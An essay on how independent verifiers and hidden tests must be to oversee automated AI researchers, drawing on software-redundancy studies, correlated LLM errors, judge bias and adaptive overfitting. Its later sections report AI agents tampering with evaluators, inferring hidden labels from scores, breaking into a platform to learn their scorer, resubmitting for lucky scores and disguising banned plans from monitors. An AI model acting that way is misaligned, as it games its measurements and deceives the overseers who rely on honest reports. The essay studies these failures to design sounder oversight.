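A verifier that is fully independent but misses 40 per cent of flaws on every kind of case has a coincident-failure ratio of exactly 1. It still lets through 0.10 × 0.40, or 4 per cent, which is more than the correlated verifier's 3.25 per cent. An independent verifier is the better choice only if it misses fewer than 32.5 per cent of flaws. A reviewer from a distant field may be independent of the agent mainly because they know little about its work, and a second copy of the agent's own model could well catch more flaws.

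The comparison changes if the team can afford two verifiers and accepts a claim only when both pass it. Adding a second verifier with the same strengths and weaknesses as the correlated one brings the escape rate down from 3.25 to about 1.7 per cent. Adding the independent one that misses 40 per cent brings it down to 1.3 per cent. So the weaker verifier is the worse choice on its own and the better choice as an addition. (These figures ignore false alarms, and a poor verifier may raise a lot of them.)

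### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers make hardware more reliable by running several copies of a part and taking a majority vote, which works when the parts wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this does not automatically apply to software, whose failures come from design faults. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in the 1970s, separate teams therefore write different programs from one specification, and the system takes a vote on the programs' outputs.

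Some engineers also proposed using such programs as an easy form of testing. They would run two of them on many inputs and treat the answer as correct whenever the two agreed, so that each program verified the other. Both uses assume that the programs rarely fail on the same input.

In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, wrote programs from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other but let them consult any reference book.

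Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. The cases were different for each program, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any output differed.

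Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs, including six that never failed. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99 per cent confidence level.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, published a few years later, gives figures that show the size of the effect. A single program failed on average 700 times in a million inputs, and a majority vote of three programs failed 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about 1.5 times, since two programs with a failure rate of 0.0007 would fail together about once in two million inputs and a group of three contains three pairs. Voting therefore removed most failures, but left more than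 twenty times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently.

Knight and Leveson wrote the reply because Avizienis and three of his former students had attacked the experiment. The critics called the programmers "classroom programmers" and the process casual. They considered 200 acceptance tests too few and conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which developers removed 82 faults from six programs and found only one identical pair.

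Knight and Leveson answered that the test should be whether two programs fail on the same input, not whether they contain identical faults, because a vote compares outputs. In their own programs, faults that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the code often caused failures on the same input. They found no sign in the published papers that the Los Angeles team had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later analysed 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

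Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for the one problem they studied, and they seem to have been right about that. It was fair to ask whether a stricter process would reduce shared failures, but nobody had yet run the controlled experiment that could answer the question.

In their reply, Knight and Leveson also cite a study of eight programs in which Shimeall and Leveson found that even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind the correlated failures. Knight and Leveson suggest that a mistake that comes naturally to programmers probably also comes naturally to the people who write the test data.

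Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption for systems that must almost never fail, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original missile specification to five agent systems running a total of 23 models and had them write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case screening and were then run on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 of these inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

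Much of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. The specification required each program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6, although they do.

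Programs in all three languages and from several agent systems failed at this step. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Anyone who used one program in such a pair to check the other would have found no disagreement.

Voting also reduced failures here. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three, and the average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. A vote removes mistakes that only one program makes, but not those that two of the three share. Ron and colleagues conclude that the technique is useful with coding agents. The figures support that for this problem, but it is only one problem, and it is forty years old, so its known pitfalls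 may well appear in the models' training data.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a much larger study, covering 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They compared programs in pairs. If one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, they would be expected to share one failure by chance (6 × 5 / 30). About 66 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance on ordinary inputs, and about 72 per cent did on edge cases, such as the largest input that a problem allows.

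In the same study, a vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was 24 per cent. Using a different model helped more than using a different programming language. Changing the prompt had almost no effect, even when the new prompt asked for unconventional solutions.

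No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98. The best combinations, which paired GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. The trade-off between competence and independence therefore also appears with real programs.

Nogueira and colleagues then read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying fault of relying on a grid's overall dimensions when the answer depended on how its values were laid out. Comparing outputs would still catch such programs wherever they failed differently. But low overlap in failures on one set of tests does not show that two models approach a problem differently, and they could fail together on another set.

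Unlike contest problems, research claims often have neither a precise specification nor a single correct behaviour, so an agent and its verifier can more easily misread them in the same way.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

Two large studies from 2025 measured shared errors on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions and of 349 models to another 12,032. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

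| Set of answers | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Helm (71 models) | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace (349 models) | 42% | 13% |

A verifier that answers each question itself and compares answers will pass a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Suppose two models each get 20 per cent of four-option questions wrong. If they err independently and choose among the wrong options at random, they are both wrong on 4 per cent of questions. They choose the same wrong answer on a third of those, so 1.3 per cent of all questions end in an undetected error. If they instead agree on 60 per cent of the questions they both get wrong, this rises to 2.4 per cent. If they also find the same questions hard and are both wrong on 10 per cent of questions, it reaches 6 per cent. The rate of undetected errors therefore depends on how often both models are wrong and how often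 they then give the same answer, but the figures in the table describe only one of these.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) combined the two in a single measure called CAPA. It works like Cohen's kappa, with chance agreement set at the level two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. Observed agreement is calculated from the probability each model gives to every option, so a model that slightly prefers an answer counts differently from one that is certain of it.

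Both groups found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In the Helm data that Kim and colleagues analysed, two models' agreement on wrong answers was about 2 percentage points higher if they came from the same company, but rose by 5 to 6 points with a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy. If this holds generally, verifiers will become less independent of producers as both improve.

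The coding results of Nogueira and colleagues suggest the opposite. The stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, apparently because they avoided the simple errors that weaker models shared. But the studies used different tasks and models, and their measures also differ, since two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs, so I don't think the trend is settled.

Multiple-choice questions also have limits as evidence about research:

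- The people who write them often include a tempting wrong option. Two models, or two students, may both choose it because it is tempting and not because they learned from the same text, so random choice is a low baseline.
- Some answer keys contain mistakes. If two models both give the right answer and the key is wrong, the comparison records a shared error. This would affect accurate models most, and could produce part of the trend with capability.
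- A research verifier has no list of options. In the deception example it has to think of refusals unprompted, and a test that offers four answers says little about what a model fails to think of.

These studies are good evidence that errors correlate across companies, but a laboratory can't use them to determine what share of an agent's flawed claims its verifier will miss.

### Judges that favour their own kind

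Many verifiers are judges, models that read work and score it. Ghanem reports that Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that such judges recognise their own output and score it higher than human raters do. The bias was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing.

Using a different model as the judge may not be enough, because judges tend to favour models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to it. Part of this is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but a significant correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 per cent. On the multiple-choice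 version of the questions, the Llama model did better, scoring 51 per cent against 41.

Some of this bias may come from a preference for familiar writing, which would remain even if the author's name were hidden. Shared mistaken beliefs are the more serious problem for research. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for other models, so style could not affect the scores. The judging model still inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it would have given the same ones. It also marked down models more accurate than itself, because its answer key counted correct answers as wrong on questions it had missed. A verifier could reject good results from a more capable automated researcher for the same reason.

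A verifier that works differently might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). They compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models that reason before they answer. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five models judged the same 5,003 items against written criteria. The items included essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies.

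The language models repeated Jev's wrong verdict in 96 per cent of the errors Jev made with most confidence, compared with about 50 per cent expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 48 per cent. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a system in which a decision model keeps the verdicts it is sure of and passes the rest to a language model. Even with the best thresholds chosen in hindsight, this system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. The system saved money but caught few additional errors.

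Some of this overlap may come from the written criteria rather than the models. The judges used criteria that the researchers had prepared, whereas most of the human raters had worked from the original instructions. On six of the seven panels that used graded scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower scores than the humans, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that unstated rating conventions could explain this. If so, the judges are interpreting the same text in the same way, and replacing one judge with another would not reduce the overlap.

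### What correlation does to a panel

A team that doubts its verifier may add more of them and average their scores. If n judges are equally noisy and each pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one judge. For independent judges it would be 1/n. The panel is therefore worth this many independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

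Nine judges whose errors are correlated at 0.5 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent judges. At that correlation, no panel counts as more than two, however large it is. At a correlation of 0.1, nine judges count as five, so finding less similar judges can help more than adding judges.

The formula describes noise in an average. It does not cover a bias that all the judges share, which adding judges does not reduce, and it can overstate the accuracy of a panel that votes. Judges like the correlated verifier above miss 5 per cent of flaws on easy cases and 55 per cent on the hard tenth. If flaws are spread evenly over the cases, the judges' misses have a correlation of 0.25, so by the formula nine of them are equivalent to three independent judges. Three independent judges who each miss 10 per cent of flaws would miss 2.8 per cent by majority vote, but the nine correlated judges miss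 6.2 per cent, barely better than the 6.4 per cent that three of them miss. On the hard cases each judge is more likely than not to miss a flaw, so adding judges makes a wrong majority verdict more likely.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) shows that agreement on a panel gives little logical support for trusting it, although teams often treat agreement as a sign of reliability. Two judges who agree may both be right or both be wrong. We can tell that at least one has made a mistake, even without knowing the right answers, only if they disagree about which answers are correct. Someone then still has to check which judge is at fault.

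### What a different vendor, training set or type of checker buys

The advice to "use a different model" is vague. Ghanem lists six things a producer and a verifier can share, and each could explain the refusal mistake in the deception example.

| What the two share | How both might come to count refusals as honest |
|---|---|
| Training data | Both learned from public graders that do so |
| Model lineage | Both descend from the same base model |
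| Vendor and training procedure | The vendor trained both to treat refusing as good behaviour |
| Tools and context | Both load the same grading library or read the same instructions |
| Method of checking | Both rely on a learned sense of what a normal grader looks like |
| Standard applied | Both follow a definition of deception that omits refusals |

Using a verifier from a different vendor changes the third row and perhaps the second. This seems to help, but less than people tend to assume. In the voting experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, mixed groups of models captured nearly twice as much of the possible gain as groups from one model, but still less than half of the possible gain. The result depended heavily on which models were combined. Groups of five drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the least correlated pair, captured 69 per cent. Company names are also not a reliable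 guide to whether models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found a Google model and a model from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection between them.

The effect of different training data is harder to measure, because vendors rarely disclose their data and all of them use much of the same public text and code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62 per cent of the programs were vulnerable and that all nine models made broadly the same errors. The shared errors are consistent with shared training data, but they could also mean that secure C is hard to write.

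Changing the type of checker can increase independence much more, within limits. Memory sanitisers, which stop a program when it reads outside its allotted memory, and proof kernels don't rely on learned patterns of what code usually looks like. Ghanem considers such tools weak in coverage, not independence. A sanitiser wouldn't flag the faulty grader, because counting a refusal as honest breaks no rule about memory. Decision models differ less from other language models than they appear to. The Decider, for example, is a language model that its makers trained further.

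None of these changes helps if the standard is wrong. Ron and colleagues traced some shared failures to a passage in the missile specification that allowed two ways of measuring an angle, which gave different answers in borderline cases. Such a flaw affects every verifier that works from the same document. Someone has to check the document against its purpose, for instance by asking whether a model that refuses half of all questions is honest in the sense intended.

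A person may be well placed to question an AI agent's research, having learned in a different way from the agent. But people lose this advantage easily. In an experiment that Ghanem cites, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. He hypothesizes that this would make reviewers more independent, and proposes an experiment to test it.

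### Measuring the ratio

Since labels are weak evidence, Ghanem proposes measuring the coincident-failure ratio, which is the verifier's miss rate on known flaws of the agent's own divided by its miss rate on independently planted ones. Suppose people have found 40 flaws in an agent's earlier graders and planted 50 more in correct graders. If the verifier misses 20 of the agent's 40 flaws and 10 of the 50 planted ones, its miss rates are 50 and 20 per cent, and the ratio is 2.5. With so few flaws, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 1.3 to 4.7.

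The result depends heavily on how hard the planted flaws are to find. If they are crude, the verifier will find them easily, and the ratio will be high even if the verifier has nothing in common with the agent. A third group of flaws, taken from other agents' work, helps show whether a high ratio comes from easy planted flaws or from a shared blind spot. If the verifier misses nearly half of those as well, real flaws are probably just harder to find than planted ones, and a more competent verifier would help more than a less similar one. If it misses only 20 per cent of them, the verifier and this agent share a blind spot, and a different model is worth trying.

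Ghanem advises repeating the measurement for each class of fault and whenever either model changes. He also advises keeping the set of flaws secret and replacing it regularly, because anyone who learns what it contains can optimise against it.

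## Keeping the measurement out of the automated researcher's reach

Independence of access means that the system producing the research can neither learn what the measurement contains nor alter it. A test for an automated researcher therefore needs the same secrecy as a set of flaws for testing a verifier, and it also needs protection from editing.

An agent that can edit the results file can report any rate of deception it likes, even if it can't see the questions. Making the files read-only prevents this, but an agent that can read the questions can still train the model on them.

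*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu, 2026) measures tampering with the evaluator separately from reading held-out data or labels during training. Its agents build machine-learning models, and a single test score decides success. Each attempt runs in a fresh workspace that records code changes and logs which files the agent opens, and detectors compare the score the agent reports with a trusted reference. In ordinary runs, agents tried to tamper with the evaluator in about half of the episodes. Locking the evaluator eliminated this but increased the median running time by 25 to 31 per cent. The lock only prevents editing, so it doesn't stop agents from reading held-out data or labels.

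An agent can also learn about a test without opening any file. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) studies language models that write and revise programs in a search loop. It argues that a test stops measuring what it should once the system being optimised can identify it, and finds that leading models exploit this knowledge even when no prompt encourages them to. Designers of computerised exams control how often each question appears for a similar reason. Agents may seek the scoring rules as well as the answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test seem mainly to have been trying to understand how their scorer worked.

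The measurement can't be kept entirely secret from the agent, because an agent that knows nothing about what counts as deception can hardly reduce it. The agent needs the specification but not the particular questions.

### Separation of duties

Businesses faced this problem long before AI, and their usual answer is separation of duties, the rule that no single party may both carry out an action and approve it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described a version for computers, called "separation of privilege", in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident or dishonest keyholder can open it.

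David Clark and David Wilson made the rule central to commercial computing in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). In their example, a company buys goods in four steps: authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice, and authorising payment once the other three are complete. An employee who controls all four can order from a company that doesn't exist and pay it. If a different person handles each step, the books should match what is in the warehouse unless some of them conspire. Clark and Wilson also held that whoever certifies a program for handling the accounts should not be allowed to run it.

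Research by an AI agent also divides into four duties.

| Duty | In the deception example | What can go wrong if the agent holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Suggesting a training method | Little, since this is the agent's job |
| Running | Training the model with the method | The agent runs something other than what it proposed |
| Scoring | Questioning the trained model and counting deceptive answers | The agent changes the count or trains on the questions |
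| Approving | Deciding whether the method obeys the rules and the result counts | The agent excuses its own shortcuts |

An agent can usually keep the jobs of proposing and running experiments, but scoring and approval have to go to someone else. Taking the experiments away from the agent would make it much less useful, and comparing the proposal with the code that ran gives similar protection.

The rule has two weaknesses here. It assumes that the parties don't conspire, but copies of the same model may reach the same convenient verdict without conspiring. It also restricts who may act but not what information passes between the parties. Even if the agent can't tamper with the scorer, each score it receives reveals a little about the hidden test.

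### How a hidden test wears out

Suppose an agent submits k models to a scorer that holds n hidden questions and returns each model's average score. Each score differs a little from the model's true performance because these n questions happen to be slightly easier or harder for that model than questions in general. This error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of questions grows.

If the agent chooses all k models before it sees any scores, the largest error among them grows only as √(log k / n). Large errors are so rare that the agent would have to submit many more models to get a slightly larger one. If the agent chooses each new model based on earlier scores, the error can grow much faster, as √(k/n).

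Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, give a simple example. An analyst has n records with d measurements each, and all the measurements are pure noise with a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The analyst asks for the average of each measurement and notes whether it is positive or negative. The analyst then builds an index that adds the positive ones, subtracts the negative ones and divides by √d, so that the index also has a standard deviation of 1. Its true average is 0, but its expected average on these records is

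√(2/π) × √(d/n) ≈ 0.8 × √(d/n)

This follows because each measured average differs from zero by about 0.8/√n. If the analyst had fixed the signs in advance, some of these differences would have cancelled out. Choosing the signs afterwards gives every difference the same sign, so they add up to about 0.8 × d/√n, and dividing by √d gives the formula. The analyst was not dishonest, and each step looks like sensible data analysis.

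The same arithmetic applies to a test with right and wrong answers, on which pure guessing scores 50 per cent. The table gives the expected score for worthless guesses if someone fixes them all in advance and reports the best, and if someone combines them according to the scores they received.

| Hidden questions | Scores returned | Best guess, all fixed in advance | Guesses combined after scoring |
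|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 55% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 51% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 51% | 56% |

Several methods allow hidden data to be reused for longer. Dwork and colleagues add noise to the answers, using techniques from differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect what the analyst sees. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of adaptive queries when the answers are exact averages, but only roughly as the square root of that number when a simple form of noise is added. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents a method in which the analyst can use the training data freely but can access the hidden data only through an algorithm that checks hypotheses and reveals little else. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a similar mechanism for competition leaderboards,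 in which the public score changes only when a submission beats the previous best. They describe the usual precautions, rounding scores and limiting resubmissions, as poorly understood heuristics.

These formulas describe an analyst who exploits every score as fully as possible, and it is less clear how much damage ordinary research does. Dwork and colleagues cited competitions on the website Kaggle, where a final test on fresh data frequently revealed significant overfitting: entrants had tuned their models to the quirks of the reused test. But in a 2019 analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

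In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude Opus research agents build models for eight datasets, with tasks from image recognition to language modelling, in runs of up to several hundred rounds. The agents saw only their scores on one hidden set. The researchers also scored the models on a second hidden set and never showed the agents those scores. The two sets of scores stayed close on all eight datasets.

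The researchers then replaced the score with a single bit, which told the agent only whether a model had beaten its previous best. The agents did as well as before or slightly better. The single bit also allows a guarantee about the accuracy of the final score. Suppose an agent makes at most 50 submissions and stops after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 submissions in about 14 million ways. The feedback can therefore have led the agent to at most 14 million different models by that point, whatever its search strategy. With this limit, the seventh improved model's score on a 5,000-question test is within 4.7 percentage points of its true performance, with 95 per cent confidence.

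Agents behaved very differently when the researchers gave them the hidden examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. For several tasks, the researchers also used smaller test sets or wrong labels that rewarded memorisation. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the agents scored more than 10 per cent better on the examples they were given than on data they had not seen. Since the instructions changed along with the access, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference.

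Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect this kind of overfitting. They had a model summarise each method in at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had the training data but no access to the test. A summary that short can usually describe a sound training method, but it can't hold thousands of memorised test answers. For all 38 overfitted checkpoints, the fresh agent failed to reproduce the score. It failed for only six of the other 64.

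### Nine agents and a remote scorer

Anthropic's researchers built a remote scorer for automated alignment research in the spring of 2026, but the agents doing the research still found ways to game it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels training data and makes many mistakes, and the agents must find a way to train a stronger model on those labels so that it performs as if it had learned from correct ones. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

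The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (trained strong model − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher were right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model could reach 80 per cent with correct labels, a PGR of 0.23 would mean that the strong model reached 64.6 per cent when trained on the teacher's labels, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean that it reached 79.4 per cent.

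Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset about which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same dataset for five days, a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent worked in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and started from a different, vague direction. The agents shared findings and code, and they reached 0.97.

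The correct labels for the training and test data stayed outside the sandboxes. To get a score, an agent sent its model's predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. No agent could edit the scorer or open the answer file, so the setup met the first part of independence of access and seemed to meet the second.

But the agents could submit as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned their test set into a validation set, which researchers use to tune a method. The 0.97 score is therefore weaker evidence than a score on held-out data, and it is also the best of many attempts. The comparison with the human result is also inexact, because the two people were tuning existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones.

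Results on other datasets are better evidence. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to judging mathematical answers and computer code, changing only the methods' settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the scores. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in code, the latter about double the human baseline. The second recovered 0.75 in mathematics but reduced performance in code. So at least one method did not rely solely on quirks of the original test.

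A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, produced a gain of half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Anthropic says the trial tested the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it tested one that had scored 0.78 on the original problem. If Wen and colleagues are right, nobody tried the method that scored 0.97 at this larger scale. They suspect they drew too weak a signal from the larger model, and note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

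The agents gamed the task in four general ways:

- They found accidental patterns in the data that went along with correct answers, which let them ignore the weak teacher.
- They repeated training with different random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- They inferred some of the hidden labels from how the score responded to their submissions.
- On the coding task, where the strong model was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, they ran the programs to find out.

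The researchers had not predicted any of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ways around it. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified such entries.

Inferring the labels is the clearest failure to restrict access, because the agents learned part of the test from their scores, the only channel open to them. Exploiting lucky starting points also depends on seeing scores. The other two tricks would have worked even if the test had been completely secret, because the agents could solve the tasks without doing the research. Extra questions from a different source did not reliably expose such tricks either, because on mathematics and code the accidental patterns also held in those questions.

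Limiting submissions therefore did little to stop the gaming. Wen and colleagues report that a limit suppressed it only at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work, and that at any practical limit the agents used their submissions more carefully. This fits the arithmetic above, in which cutting the number of scores from 400 to 100 only halves the possible error. An agent can also save its submissions for the few questions where learning a hidden label helps most, and some of the tricks hardly need scores.

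The form of the submission probably mattered more. These agents had the test questions and submitted an answer to each one, so they could learn about a particular question from a change in the score. If they had submitted a trained model and never seen the questions, singling out one question would have been much harder.

### A separate account and approval for exact code

Chen and colleagues made this change, among others, in their August 2026 study of deception and nine other faults. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. Each agent received the names of the three to five benchmarks that would score its work and the untrained model's score on each, but none of the test questions.

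After training a model, an agent handed it to a separate evaluator, which ran the benchmarks and returned a score for each, along with a geometric mean. The geometric mean falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't do well by overfitting one benchmark and neglecting the rest. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

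Each fault also had one held-out benchmark, which the agents' instructions didn't name. Its data was stored under a separate user account, and the operating system blocked the agents' account from reading it. Unlike an instruction not to look, a file permission works whether or not the agent intends to obey the rules.

Before training, each agent also had to write a short paper on its method, covering the objective, the data and the reasons for expecting the method to work. The system froze the paper and later attached it to the result, so the agent could not rewrite its hypothesis to fit the outcome.

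Two AI monitors checked the agent's work before its code ran. One read the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or copying a more capable model's answers. The other compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed in any way that mattered. Approval covered only that exact code, so any later change needed a new approval, and the evaluator scored only approved code. This corresponds to the rule in Clark and Wilson's company that nobody pays an invoice until the delivery matches the order.

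The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten faults. The gains largely persisted in larger models and in longer simulated conversations, which another Claude model conducted and judged. On the benchmarks whose scores the agents could see, the best methods closed 26 per cent of the gap to a perfect score for sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and 96 per cent for reward hacking, with the other faults in between. Chen and colleagues warn that these figures are biased upwards, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results.

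The held-out results matter more here than they would with bigger tests, because the benchmarks averaged about 200 questions. By the earlier arithmetic, 150 scores on 200 yes-or-no questions could lift worthless guesses to about 75 per cent. These agents couldn't have used their scores nearly as efficiently, since each submission had to be a model trained within half an hour, but the theory alone offers little reassurance about tests that small. The held-out benchmark lost much less of its value as a test, because the agents never saw its scores. However, the researchers used it to choose which of the leading methods to test on larger models and in conversations. For those methods it served partly as a validation set, so the conversations were the cleaner test.

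The isolation also had a gap, because many of the benchmarks are public and the agents could search the web. File permissions protected only the copy on the evaluator's account. An agent could presumably have downloaded a benchmark it knew by name, and only the monitors guarded against training on it. The instructions didn't name the held-out benchmark, which made it harder to find, although an agent that had read the literature might have guessed the name.

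The study's title on arXiv, a public server for research papers, says that automated researchers can mitigate "well-characterized" alignment failures. The version on Anthropic's website has a more confident title, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Its abstract says that the methods preserve general capability, while the arXiv abstract says they "largely" preserve it. The cautious wording fits the results better. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The test had only 200 questions, so the evaluator could not rule out chance and let the methods pass.

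### What 39 detected cheats can show

After the runs, Chen and colleagues had another monitor search the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning. It confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported result.

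The percentage depends on what counts as cheating. Some researchers would call resubmission poor practice but not cheating. Without the resubmission cases, 13 remain, or 0.8 per cent.

A count of detected cheats is also a minimum. If the monitor caught half of all cheating, the true number would be 78, or 4.9 per cent of attempts. If it caught a fifth, the number would be 195, or 12.2 per cent. Chen and colleagues write that "detectable" cheating is rare, and the count can't support a stronger claim without an estimate of how much the monitor misses.

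The choice of monitor makes the miss rate harder to guess. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code beforehand and checked the suspected cases afterwards. A different model, Claude Sonnet 5, did the first screening. It read each record in sections and scored each section for suspicion from 1 to 5. If any section scored 4 or more, Opus 4.8 reviewed the whole record. Opus 4.8 could then clear an agent, but it could not find a cheat that Sonnet 5 had overlooked. If Opus 4.8 was too lenient towards its own kind of reasoning, the count of cheats was too low.

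The reviewer may be somewhat lenient, because when an agent talks itself into a shortcut, the reviewer reads an argument that the agent's own model found convincing. One agent described resubmission as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" and concluded that repeating the run was rational. The reviewer did confirm such cases, so it doesn't accept every excuse, but it had a written rule against picking lucky runs. If both models share a habit that no rule mentions, such as counting refusals as honest, both would probably treat it as ordinary research.

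Using the same model also has advantages. Opus 4.8 is capable enough to follow what the agent did, has no stake in the leaderboard when it begins the review, and is told to look for cheating. This may work well against crude tricks that an agent spells out in its reasoning. The agents in this study seem to have been fairly open, and Chen and colleagues say the agents were not strongly trying to evade detection. The count could fall even as cheating increased if a model hid its intentions better.

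The main results depend less on the monitor than the count of cheating attempts does. File permissions don't rely on the judgement of Opus 4.8, and neither does the finding that the top methods beat the untrained model on questions the agents never saw. That finding would still hold if the monitor had missed a hundred unsuccessful attempts to cheat, but it would be in doubt if the monitor had missed an agent that trained on a public copy of the held-out benchmark. That is therefore the first kind of cheating to test the monitor on, by planting known examples and counting how many it catches.

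People could also read some of the 1,562 records in which the monitor confirmed nothing. If they read 100 at random and found no cheating, they could be 95 per cent confident that the rate among those records was below about 3 per cent. There could still be up to around 46 undetected cases, more than the monitor found in total. If they read 500 and found no cheating, that upper limit would fall to about nine.

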